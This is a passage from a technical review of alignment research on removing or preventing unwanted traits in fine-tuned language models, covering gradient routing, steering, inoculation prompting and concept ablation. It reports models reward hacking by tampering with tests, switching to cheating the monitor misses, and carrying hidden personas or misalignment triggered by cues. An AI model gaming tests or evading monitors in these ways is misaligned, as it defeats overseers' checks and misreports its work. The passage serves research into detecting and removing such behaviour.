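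The methods differed most when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. They measured how much of a subject remained after deletion by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. The ratio was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Filtering and adapters treat unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learn the sensitive subjects from it. With routing, every module helps predict unlabelled text. The team attributes routing's advantage to absorption but did not test this directly. They also leave open what happens when the missing labels are not random, which matters because an automatic labeller tends to miss the same kinds of text each time.

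They repeated the experiment with complete labels at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Routing stayed close to filtering at every size. Larger routed models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and they recovered less when the team fine-tuned them on 512 passages about those subjects. The number of passages stayed fixed while the training data grew, so the attack became relatively weaker. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

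*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual sources, giving each one its own combination of removable neurons.

### Why dispositions may be different

These experiments show that developers can choose where a model stores knowledge, but there are several reasons to doubt that they can do the same for a trait such as sycophancy.

A trait is harder to label than a topic. No particular words identify a dishonest answer the way "virus" helps identify a text about viruses. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, points out that whether a statement is honest depends partly on what the model believes. Text that shows an abstract trait also contains much the model should learn, and routing the whole text sends that to the removable part too.

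Fine-tuning also starts from a different point. Most of the models above began with random weights, so the deleted part held knowledge that they had never had anywhere else. A model being fine-tuned can usually show the trait already, if Beckmann and Butlin are right that a persona vector only makes existing abilities accessible. Deleting the part would then remove the new tendency but not the underlying ability, and a little retraining might restore the trait. Fast relearning would therefore be weaker evidence of failed removal for a trait than for knowledge of biology.

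The trainers chose which part of the model would learn the trait. Their success does not show that ordinary fine-tuning puts a trait in any one place, or that anyone could find that place afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports attempts to edit broad misalignment out of the weights after ordinary fine-tuning, which failed in every set of directions tried. But the directions used in the three main edits overlapped with the misalignment no more than expected by chance. The changes from fine-tuning were heavily concentrated in another set of directions, which the researchers did not edit after training, so they may have missed a place where the misalignment could be removed.

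### Routing reward hacking

*Selective modularity* proposed testing whether routing works on dispositions by letting a model learn reward hacking in one region and then deleting that region. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on pretrained language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using a method called GRAFT.

1. Freeze the model and add two adapters of equal size, one to keep and one to delete.
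2. Let the model attempt each task with both adapters attached, and use a monitor to flag the cheating that it can detect.
3. When the monitor flags an answer, update only the deletable adapter, at double strength. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the kept adapter on similar tasks that offer no way to cheat.
5. Delete the other adapter.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. Step 3 uses double strength for the same reason, since flagged answers would otherwise produce less learning than others, which would act as a mild penalty.

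The team trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, which a model can pass by tampering with the test. Their monitor caught answers that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed answers that deleted the rule against reusing numbers or substituted an easier puzzle.

| Training | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
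| Two adapters without routing, one then deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalty stopped the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model learned to delete the rule instead, which the monitor did not detect. After GRAFT, the model cheated less than at the start, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and those models solved fewer puzzles. When the team changed half of the training prompts so that cheating on them earned no reward, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

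### A tendency or a trick

To check whether the deletable adapter had learned only the trick of replacing a test, Ward and colleagues gave the model programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for coders, in a format similar to that of the puzzles. With both adapters attached, the model cheated on 39.6% of the problems, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its program, which it could not have practised on the puzzles. With the deletable adapter removed, it cheated on 9.9%.

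This is good evidence that the adapter had learned something broader than the original trick, and that deleting it removed that broader tendency. But the tendency was still narrow, since the adapter hardly changed the rate of cheating in four of the five other prompt formats the researchers tried. The kept adapter had also been trained on honest LeetCode solutions in step 4, which may have helped keep the final rate low.

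### Three explanations of the result

GRAFT can produce an honest model for reasons other than storing the cheating in a removable part. Ward's team describes three mechanisms that could reduce what the kept adapter learns from undetected cheating.

Undetected cheating may rarely happen. In the puzzle experiment, the model already earned full reward by replacing the test. It had nothing to gain from the other methods and did not learn them, so there was little unlabelled cheating to absorb.

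Another possible explanation is inoculation. Both adapters are attached during training, so the deletable one may work like an inoculation adapter that is still being trained. The kept adapter would then not learn the trait because the deletable one supplies it.

The last is absorption, in which a larger share of each update goes to the deletable adapter because that adapter already contains the relevant features. The team considers its evidence for this weak. In exploratory tests, the difference in update size between the two adapters was less clear than Shilov's team had found.

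Smaller experiments show that the first mechanism can't be the full explanation. The team trained a model with 135 million weights on six simple tasks. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". A model that lost reward for flagged words learned to say "indeed" constantly. In some tasks, GRAFT models kept cheating undetected throughout training but rarely did so after the deletion. Either inoculation or absorption could explain this.

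In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of records of stronger models working through programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating records had labels. The researchers then gave the model 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated. The model before fine-tuning and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with the same two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%.

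If deletion had only removed what the model learned in training, the GRAFT model should have cheated about as often as the untrained one. Its rate of zero suggests that the kept adapter learned something that works against cheating, or against obeying instructions to cheat. Similarly, oversupplying the trait in the toy example pushed the remaining weight below its starting point. GRAFT also did better here than an inoculation adapter trained in advance and then frozen, so inoculation by a fixed adapter cannot be the whole explanation. But the team ran each method only once, and most methods produced similarly low rates when the instruction to cheat was absent.

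### When routing fails

Routing leaves the reward unchanged, so it cannot help when cheating replaces honest attempts at the task. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, so there were no honest solutions to reward and the kept adapter had nothing useful to learn. A penalty did slightly better here because it made some honest attempts worthwhile.

Unflagged answers train both adapters, so the deletable one may also learn part of the real task, which is then lost when developers delete it. Without step 4, which trains the kept adapter separately, performance after deletion fell almost to zero in two of the six simple tasks. In the puzzle experiment, skipping this step made no clear difference.

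The method also needs a monitor that can detect some of the bad behaviour. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a forum post about experiments on Qwen3-4B, tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector made from 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions. Early results looked excellent because the cheating examples came from another source, so almost any meaningful vector could separate them from the model's own answers. A vector for vampires versus werewolves worked just as well. After this flaw was corrected, no vector identified cheating precisely enough to replace the monitor.

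The author then used the vector only to set the starting weights of two adapters, so that one would be more likely to learn cheating. Training used no labels, and deleting that adapter reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%. When the author reversed the vector, the final rate was 22%, so most of the reduction apparently did not depend on which adapter was initially set up to learn cheating.

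## What steering and inoculation do to the training signal

The first view is that the model never learns a trait because developers supply it from outside. Steering and inoculation leave no part of the network to delete, so testing this view requires examining the training signal. If supplying the trait works only by relieving the pressure to learn it, as Tan and colleagues suggest for inoculation, that pressure should be close to zero while the prompt or vector is in place. Cancelling the pressure by some other means should then protect the model just as well.

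Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same malicious conversations they used to study steering. They first published their results in April 2026 and released a revision in November with better-matched comparisons and more cautious conclusions. The revision describes the change in the gradient as one effect of the two methods, not a full explanation of either.

### Matching the strength of the two methods

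Both methods vary in strength, so comparing a weak version of one with a strong version of the other would reveal little. The parameter ε sets the strength of steering. For inoculation, Grant's team gave each training example one prompt drawn at random from a set, and varied the size of the set. Smaller sets protected better. The trained models' average malice score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 1.7 with a single prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

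In the April version, the team set both strengths without giving a reason. For the revision, they matched the strengths by their side effects. They converted every answer in the malicious data to capital letters, so that the data contained a harmless style as well as malice, and then measured how much of the style the model still learned under each method.

1. Without protection, the model wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals after training.
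2. The smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of this had three prompts (54.8% capitals).
3. The steering strength that came closest to the same figure was 2 (50.8% capitals).

On the questions used for this calibration, the two methods also gave similar protection against malice, with scores of 31.5 for inoculation and 37.5 for steering, compared with 91.9 without protection. The match is fairly coarse, because the share of capitals jumped from 3.6% with two prompts to 54.8% with three. The team then used these settings on the original data, without the capitals.

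### The push along the evil vector

The main measurement compares the evil persona vector, v, with the direction in which gradient descent pushes an activation. For the activation h_t at layer 20 and token t, the push is

g_t = −∂L/∂h_t,

where L is the loss. The researchers took the cosine of the angle between this push and the vector, and averaged it over tokens:

C = average over t of (g_t · v) / (‖g_t‖ ‖v‖).

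C is positive when the data push the model towards the trait and negative when they push it away. The team computed C on 200 of the malicious conversations before any training, with the vector, the prompts or neither in place.

| | No protection | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine C before training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
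| Change in activations along v after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

All the cosines are small. The space has thousands of dimensions, and most of the push at any one token concerns which word comes next, so even a real push towards malice is only a small part of the total.

Inoculation removed about four fifths of the push towards the trait, while steering reversed it. Compared with no protection, the inoculation prompts raised the probability the model gave the malicious training text by about 40% per token, as the explaining-away account predicts. The steering vector lowered it by about 23%, so steering at this strength cannot be protecting the model by making the text less surprising.

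These results resemble the toy example, where the push on w is 1 − w − s. Inoculation looks like s = 1, where the push starts at zero, and steering looks like s = 2, where the push starts out negative.

The activation gradient is only a guide to what training will do, because gradient descent changes weights and not activations. All tokens share the same weights, so the push at one token also moves the activations at others. To a first approximation, one training step changes the activation at token t by

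Δh_t ≈ η J_t Σ_t′ J_t′ᵀ g_t′,

where η is the learning rate, J_t describes how h_t responds to each weight, and the sum runs over every token t′. To see how much this matters, Grant's team took a single training step on each of 100 conversations and measured how the activations moved. Compared with an unprotected step, steering turned the movement at layer 20 away from the evil vector in all 100 cases, and inoculation did so in 93. The gradient therefore predicts the direction of the early changes reasonably well.

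### Why loss and gradient may be one signal

It is tempting to count inoculation's lower loss and its weaker push towards the trait as two separate pieces of evidence. But for a steering vector, the two are mathematically linked. Raising ε slightly moves every activation at the steered layer by the same small step along v, so the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = −Σ_t g_t · v.

Adding more of the vector lowers the loss as long as the total push is towards the trait. The loss is lowest where the total push along v is zero, and it rises past that point because the push is then against the trait. The same is true of the toy example, because its loss has the same slope with respect to s as with respect to w.

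Grant and colleagues checked this link on 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt. C doesn't follow the total push exactly, because it weights every token equally, even those with very small gradients. But in every case C changed sign at a strength within 0.41 units of the one that gave the lowest loss, and usually much closer. With evil prompts, the strength that gave the evil vector's lowest loss moved towards zero, presumably because the prompts already supplied some of what the vector would have added.

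The equation is exact only for a vector. A prompt can also lower the loss in ways unrelated to v, such as by making particular words more likely, so the team says only that the fall in loss and the change in gradient may be two summaries of the same training signal.

### Editing the gradient during training

Showing that a method changes the gradient along v does not show that this change protects the model. To test that, the researchers edited the gradient directly. They split the push at each token into a part along v, of size a, and everything else. They left the rest alone and changed a in one of three ways:

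- **Forced against the trait:** a became −|a|, so any push towards the trait turned into an equal push away from it.
- **Forced towards the trait:** a became |a|.
- **Removed:** a became 0.

They applied the edit after all 28 layers. They trained for one pass over the data instead of three because forcing the sign for longer made training unstable. The table gives the evil scores after training.

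| | No edit | Forced against | Removed | Forced towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.0 | 0.5 | 89.6 | 96.1 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 90.7 |

Forcing the gradient against the trait prevented almost all of the malice, and the model's answers stayed mostly coherent (81.8 out of 100, compared with 89.4 without the edit). The same edits along a random direction left the evil score at its unprotected level of 90 to 92. On harmless data, forcing the gradient towards the trait raised the evil score from 0 to 97.7, although coherence fell to 47.5. So the direction of the gradient along v can determine whether the model becomes malicious.

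Inoculation reduced the push along v to nearly zero. But removing the push entirely barely changed what the unprotected model learned, so inoculation must protect the model in some other way. Consistent with this, the inoculated model's score stayed at about 1 when the researchers removed the push.

Steering's protection depends partly on the push along v. Removing that push raised the steered model's score from 23.6 to 43.2, still less than half the unprotected score. This eliminated about 30% of the protection, and the rest must come from other effects of having the vector in the forward pass.

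The inoculation results apply only to a short training run of one pass. With the same three prompts, the evil score was 1.2 after one pass and 31.6 after the usual three passes. Whatever protects the model early in training becomes less effective later, and the edits do not show why.

Forcing the sign is also much cruder than steering. When the team kept forcing the gradient against the trait for three passes, the average activation along v went from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model produced gibberish. With ordinary steering, it went from −22.8 to −30.2 and stayed there, because steering's push weakens as the model adjusts. The forced push continues however far the activations have moved. But steering at a strength of 100 also drove the activations to about −862 and made the model incoherent.

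### Where the toy example fails

The toy example correctly predicts how the push under steering changes during training. At s = 2, the push starts at −1 and shrinks to 0 as w falls to −1. Removing s at the end would make the push towards the trait 2, twice its original value. In Qwen, C measured with the vector in place went from −0.0226 to −0.0040 over training. Measured without the vector, it rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. If a developer removed the vector and kept training on the same malicious data, the push would start out more closely aligned with the trait than in the original model.

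The toy example is a much worse predictor of how much of the trait the model learns. In it, the model learns none of the trait at the steering strength where the loss is lowest. In Qwen, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, so a model trained at strength 1 should have ended up slightly less malicious than it began. Instead, its evil score was 63.3, and the score fell to about 3 only at a strength of 9.

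One possible reason is that a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token, so even at the strength where the average push is zero, some tokens still push towards the trait and others away from it. But this cannot be the full explanation, because removing the push at every token and every layer also failed to prevent learning.

The main problem is that the toy model can learn the trait through only one weight, while a language model has many. A persona vector captures one direction associated with malice, and the rest of the gradient can still increase malice through other directions. After training, with the vector removed, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units further from the evil end of v than the original model's, yet its evil score was 33.3 and the original model's was 0. This supports the explanation, because the steered model had learned some malice that its position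 along v does not reflect.

The reversal along the evil vector, v, is a small part of what steering does to the gradient, although the edits show that it matters. Grant and colleagues looked for the directions that best describe how each method changes the gradient across conversations. A single direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of steering's change, compared with 38.9% for inoculation. Steering's main direction had a cosine of only 0.254 with v, and the team calculated that at most about 8% of the squared size of steering's change lies along v.

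### What inoculation might be cancelling

Inoculation might still relieve the pressure to learn a trait if it acts across many directions at once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers some support, because it measures the pressure through the model's preferences between answers instead of along one vector. The researcher took pairs of prewritten answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to questions unrelated to the training data, and calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of the misaligned answers relative to the aligned ones.

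That step pushed the model less towards the misaligned answers with an inoculation prompt than with a scrambled prompt of the same length, whose own effect was only about a tenth as large. Tan and colleagues' explanation predicts this result, but the researcher did not train the inoculated model any further, so the experiment does not show how much protection the change would have given.

Grant's team tried to use vectors to reproduce the effect of inoculation. They measured how much the inoculation prompts shifted the average activation at each layer, then trained the model with those shifts added at every layer and no prompt in the text. The model was well protected, with an evil score of 13.0 for the version based on three prompts and 2.6 for the version based on one. But inoculation's gradient was less similar to the imitation's (average cosine 0.428) than to that of ordinary unprotected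 training (0.665). Adding the full shift at every layer may have made the total shift too large, since each layer also receives the earlier additions. Even so, the result shows that two methods can protect a model about equally well while giving it quite different training signals.

The effect of rotating prompts is also hard to explain if inoculation simply cancels pressure. In tests with sycophantic data, the unprotected model scored 94.1 for sycophancy. Models trained with one fixed prompt scored 5.6 on average, and a model trained with five prompts in rotation scored 79.5. The push along the sycophancy vector was about the same with fixed and rotating prompts. On that view, rotation should make little difference if each prompt explains the data about as well as a fixed one does. The team suggests that the difference comes from how consistent the prompt is from one training step to the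 next. The cue view would explain this more easily, because a model can more readily tie what it learns to a prompt that is always the same.

### Training a model that is already malicious

The difference between steering and inoculation is clearest in a model that has the trait before protection begins. Grant and colleagues first trained Qwen on the malicious conversations without protection, which gave it an evil score of 91.7. After a second round of training on the same conversations, the score was 91.4 without protection, about 30 with steering at strength 2, and about 3 with steering at strength 9. Sets of one to ten inoculation prompts lowered it by at most 1.6 points, even though a single prompt had prevented almost all of the malice when the original model was trained.

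At each strength, steering brought the malicious model to nearly the same score as a model that had started out harmless. The final level of the trait depended on the vector, not the starting point. The same happens in the toy example, where w ends at 1 − s wherever it starts.

Inoculation does not fit that rule. A malicious model already predicts malicious text well, so a prompt can do little to improve its predictions. The toy example could represent this by making the total strength of the trait equal to the larger of w and s instead of their sum. A prompt with s = 1 would then prevent a model that starts at w = 0 from learning the trait. It would leave a model at w = 1 unchanged, since the total already matches the data.

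The rule is too strict for milder cases. The team also trained models on less extreme data, such as advice to exploit people's emotional vulnerabilities.

| Score | Longer first training | Shorter first training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| After it, no protection | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| Single inoculation prompt (average of six) | 25.5 | 23.8 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

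Single prompts removed some of the existing trait, and removed more after the shorter first training. This suggests that inoculation works better while the data is still somewhat unlikely under the model, although the two starting models were also trained with different random seeds. In the model with the longer training, C on this data had fallen from 0.0141 to −0.0039 before the second round began, so there was no longer a push towards the trait for a prompt to cancel. Steering still worked because the vector creates its own push away from the trait.

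This also explains the last row of the first table. Steering leaves a lasting shift away from the trait in the model's weights, while inoculation leaves a small shift towards it. The two models had almost the same evil score but had moved in opposite directions along the vector.

### Other traits and models

If these methods worked mainly by changing C, a larger change should give better protection. The team measured both for several other traits in the same model. In the table, shifts are changes in C relative to unprotected training, and scores measure the trait after training.

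| Trait | Score, no protection | Steering: shift in C | Steering: score | Inoculation: shift in C | Inoculation: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking like a pirate | 87.9 | −0.0750 | 0.0 | −0.0381 | 0.0 |
| Hallucination | 99.3 | −0.0526 | 86.0 | −0.0033 | 60.7 |
| Malice | 91.6 | −0.0336 | 32.8 | −0.0099 | 31.6 |
| Writing in capitals | 97.8 | −0.0293 | 0.0 | −0.0116 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | 94.2 | −0.0220 | 37.1 | −0.0057 | 17.8 |
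| Answering in Spanish | 79.2 | +0.0004 | 0.0 | −0.0029 | 0.9 |

Hallucination and Spanish are the clearest exceptions. Steering against hallucination produced one of the largest shifts but the weakest protection, even at strength 9. Steering with the Spanish vector at strength 2 blocked the trait completely, although C hardly changed. This is partly because of the strength at which C was measured. C was strongly negative at strengths 1.5 and 3, but close to zero in a narrow range around 2, where the vector had already raised the loss by several units. A single measurement can therefore be misleading when a vector disrupts the model this much.

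A model can learn a trait without any initial push along the trait's vector. Before training, C for sycophancy was slightly negative (−0.0013), yet the unprotected model learned the trait almost fully. Hallucination in the smaller Qwen3-4B is a more extreme case. The push was against the trait's vector at all five layers the team tried, yet training still raised the score to 99.2. Steering had no push towards the trait to reverse, and it failed, leaving the score at 98.5. Inoculation reduced the score to 56.3.

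The size of the shift in C also didn't predict the evil score when the team trained other models on the malicious data. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted C by −0.0680, and the trained model had an evil score of 55.8. A single inoculation prompt shifted C by −0.0098, about a seventh as much, but the trained model scored 0.9. The contrast was similar in Qwen3-4B.

The size could be a poor guide for several reasons. C is an average of angles, so it leaves out how large each push is. The team usually measured it once, before training, but the push changes as the model learns. Persona vectors may also represent some traits more completely than others.

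The sign of C is more useful than its size. In all four models, steering with the evil vector reversed the push towards malice and gave at least some protection, while a random vector of the same size did not reverse the push in the three models added for comparison. The sign also helped to predict when one trait's vector would protect against another trait. Before training, the evil vector pushed against both malice and sycophancy, while the sycophancy vector pushed almost entirely against sycophancy. After training at strength 5, the evil vector had cut learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector had cut learned malice only from 91.7 to 81.4. Computing C takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred conversations, so developers could use it to reject a poor vector before training. The team warns that a favourable sign is neither necessary nor sufficient for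 protection.

### Removing the direction instead of adding it

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite of preventative steering in 2025. In concept ablation fine-tuning, developers find one or more directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the model's activations during training. For a single direction u of length 1, each activation becomes

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

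Later layers then receive no information along u. Riché and colleagues note that the removal applies in both the forward and backward passes, which distinguishes it from the gradient edits above.

| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Adds the direction | No direct edit |
| Grant's removal of the gradient | No edit | Removes the direction |
| Concept ablation | Removes the direction | Removes the direction |

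In the toy example, ablating the trait from the forward pass would hold its total strength at 0 whatever the value of w. The loss would stay at 0.5, and w would not move because changing it could not reduce the loss. Steering and ablation could both keep a model from learning a trait, but ablation leaves the error in place and prevents the model from reducing it by learning the trait.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this kind of removal on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researcher ran the original model on the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing the same number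 of random directions left it at 27.5%.

The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for learning that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. The score came from the same alignment ratings, and a model that gives only good answers fails a test of bad advice by definition, so the drop is not independent evidence of damage. When the researcher used harmless training data instead, the model still learned its task fully. But the experiment cannot show whether ablation removed a malicious disposition or the ability to portray any bad character.

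The researcher also tried removing the directions only from the weight updates, leaving the forward pass unchanged. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the edit. Grant's team had also found that removing a direction only from the backward pass has almost no effect. Neither comparison is exact, because the two experiments edited different gradients and the weight experiment trained fewer parts of the network than the ablation experiment did. Still, both suggest that changing what the model can use in the forward pass matters more than blocking one direction of learning.

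Ablation also differs from subtracting the vector. The same paper cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona vector during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, in one run on a model with 7 billion weights. The toy example predicts this increase when s is negative. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction in two models of other sizes, misalignment fell. A model can make up for a fixed subtraction by producing more of the trait, but ablation removes whatever the model produces along that direction.

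Training may still change the model along another direction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that limits how much training strengthens a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment. Across six kinds of training data, it reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task. With prolonged training, however, the misalignment returned, and the evidence suggested that it relied on other features or layers. Blocking the original features doesn't reduce the training error, so training still favors any other change that does.

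Supplying the trait seems to work somewhat better in practice than ablating it. In Riché and colleagues' nine experiments, concept ablation was on average worse than either steering or inoculation prompting at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one, though results varied a lot between experiments. But on the three traits that prompts could not draw out, ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting.

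## Whether the trait returns when a cue is present

An inoculation prompt might protect a model even if it did not reduce the pressure to learn the trait. The prompt appears in every training example and never afterwards, so the model could learn the trait fully but show it only when the prompt is present. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). They define a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if, after training, the model shows the trait much more strongly with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it.

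A test without the prompt gives the same result whether the model never learned the trait or learned to show it only when a cue is present.

### Prompts unrelated to the trait

If conditionalization were the only effect, the prompt's meaning would not matter. Any fixed sentence would suppress everything the model learned from the data, including both the unwanted traits and the ones the developer wanted.

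Riché and Warncke looked for these signs by repeating seven experiments from the two original studies of inoculation prompting. They trained some models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, after checking that the prompts did not draw out the traits. In five of the experiments, irrelevant prompts suppressed some of the behavior the model would otherwise have shown. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, they made both habits spread more. The remaining experiment was inconclusive.

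A mismatch between the training and test prompts had a similar effect, even though no one had tried to protect the model. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with a request to be a helpful assistant, it showed much less emergent misalignment than a model trained and tested with the same prompt. Varying the prompts does not fully solve the problem, because a model can tie a trait to the markers that open and close a system prompt, whatever the prompt contains.

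Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which should make it harder for the model to rely on one sentence. In their first experiment, the fixed prompt had almost eliminated the wanted traits, and rewording it restored them while the unwanted traits stayed suppressed. In most of the other experiments, the unwanted trait came back too, and with insecure code the protection disappeared entirely. These results are hard to interpret because rewording may weaken real inoculation as well as conditionalization.

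They point out another way to misread such experiments. If the data consist of harmful medical advice and the prompt asks for harmful medical advice, the prompt accounts for nearly everything in the data, so the model has little left to learn of any kind. A researcher who measures only broad misalignment could mistake this general lack of learning for selective protection.

Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the unwanted trait, but they could not determine how much of the benefit comes from conditionalization on cues. Their models were fairly small, and each result comes from a single training run.

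They suggest that successful inoculation also involves a cue: the model quickly learns to show the unwanted trait when the prompt is present, so it doesn't need to learn a general version. If so, the view that the trait is supplied from outside and the cue view would describe two stages of one process, in which the prompt first draws out some of the trait and training then strengthens the link between the prompt and the trait.

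### Testing other prompts and vectors

Grant and colleagues had found that random and sycophancy vectors gave almost no protection against malicious data, and they ran the same kind of test with prompts. The table shows the malice that remained after training as a share of the unprotected model's malice.

| Added during training only | Malice remaining |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 98% |
| Sycophancy vector | 95% |
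| Random factual sentence | 97% |
| Neutral instruction | 95% |
| Request for sycophancy (average of several) | 66% |
| Evil vector, strength 2 | 36% |
| Single request for malice | 2% |

A meaningless cue did not protect this model. The requests for sycophancy are harder to classify because malice scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording, compared with 91.7 for the unprotected model.

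These results seem to conflict with Riché and Warncke's. One likely reason is that Grant's team put the inoculation prompt in the user's message and used the same short system prompt in both training and testing. Most of the training context was therefore still present when they tested the model.

They then tested the same models with Qwen's default system prompt instead. The unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. The steered model's score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and that of the model inoculated with three rotating prompts fell from 31.6 to 1.2. Most of the malice that remained after either method therefore depended on the training context, which for the steered model included no inoculation prompt. Models trained with requests for sycophancy lost 51.1 points, while the model trained with a random vector lost 5.3.

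An unfamiliar system prompt can therefore make a method look better than it is. A developer who tested only with Qwen's default prompt would conclude that requests for sycophancy protect well against malice, but the same models were often malicious under the prompt used in training.

Another experiment, using the capitalised version of the malicious data, suggests how a prompt becomes a cue. With a single request for malice, the model learned only 2% of the capitalisation that an unprotected model learned. With a single request for capitals that didn't mention malice, it learned only 18% of the malice. With neutral or random prompts, it learned at least 92% of the malice.

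A request for capitals does not make malice less surprising, so explaining away cannot easily account for its effect. But neutral prompts fail, so the cue cannot be purely arbitrary. The prompt apparently has to account for something in the data before the model associates the rest with it, which is close to the two-stage process that Riché and Warncke propose. Training details also matter a good deal. With three rotating prompts instead of one, requests for malice left 51% of the capitalisation in place, and requests for capitals left 80% of the malice. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that an arbitrary cue is not enough, and leave open that inoculation works partly by association.

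### Restoring the inoculation prompt

The most direct test is to put the prompt back after training. Dubiński and colleagues did this with data that gave GPT-4.1 a hidden persona. Ninety training examples paired personal questions, such as one about a favourite composer, with answers that fit Hitler's biography without naming him. Each of these questions included an instruction to use an unusual answer format. The other examples, about 3,000, were ordinary. After normal training, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers when the question included that instruction.

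The researchers then trained ten models on the same data with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without this prompt, four models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The researchers excluded one model in which inoculation had failed. When they restored the prompt, the other models claimed to be Hitler almost 100% of the time, about three times as often as models trained without inoculation.

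The prompt doesn't mention Hitler, so the models could not have produced this answer just by obeying it. Training had put the persona into the weights, and inoculation had changed the conditions under which it appeared.

Other system prompts also brought the persona back, including some with a similar meaning to the inoculation prompt, some that gave the opposite instruction, and some that merely shared a few words with it. The effect varied widely between training runs. One prompt about role-play produced the persona 0% of the time in some models and 90% of the time in others, though the models differed only in their random seeds. A developer who tested only one model could easily miss a cue that brings the persona back in another.

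Broad misalignment changed much less than the persona did. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% for unprotected models without a prompt. A second inoculation prompt, a request for answers that a famous twentieth-century person might give, worked better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. The researchers warn against treating either prompt as typical.

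They found a similar problem with insecure code. They trained eight GPT-4.1 models on it with a prompt that described a malicious assistant, then tested them with a range of other system prompts. Harmless instructions, including instructions to be honest, triggered substantial misalignment. The same instructions did not trigger it in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code, so the misalignment must come from training on insecure code and not from obedience to the test prompt.

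### Cues that nobody added

Conditional misalignment can also arise without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński's team retested models that had seemed unharmed in the original study after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When the team framed its questions as preparation for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code still almost never did. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. The users' stated purpose apparently worked like an inoculation prompt for GPT-4.1 and also created a cue.

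In another experiment, the cue was a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on a test of truthfulness. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, the model gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time on the three questions they highlight. The cue brought out broad misalignment, since these answers could concern topics far from cooking.

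The team gives the same explanation for all these results. A model can lower its loss on bad data by changing its behaviour everywhere or only in contexts like those in the data, and ordinary training does some of both. Inoculation and harmless examples reduce the general change, but they don't necessarily remove the conditional one. In the toy example, w is the general weight and u is the weight that acts only with a cue.

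### Training on the model's own answers

Anthropic used inoculation prompting successfully in reinforcement learning, where models learned from their own answers, whereas most of the experiments above trained models on answers from other sources. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the source of the answers matters.

The researchers trained two GPT-4.1 models on trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. One model trained on answers that GPT-4.1 had written under the inoculation prompt, and the other on answers from Qwen3-32B. A model that trains on its own answers with the same prompt has almost nothing to learn, so the researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", which gave both models a small, arbitrary change to learn.

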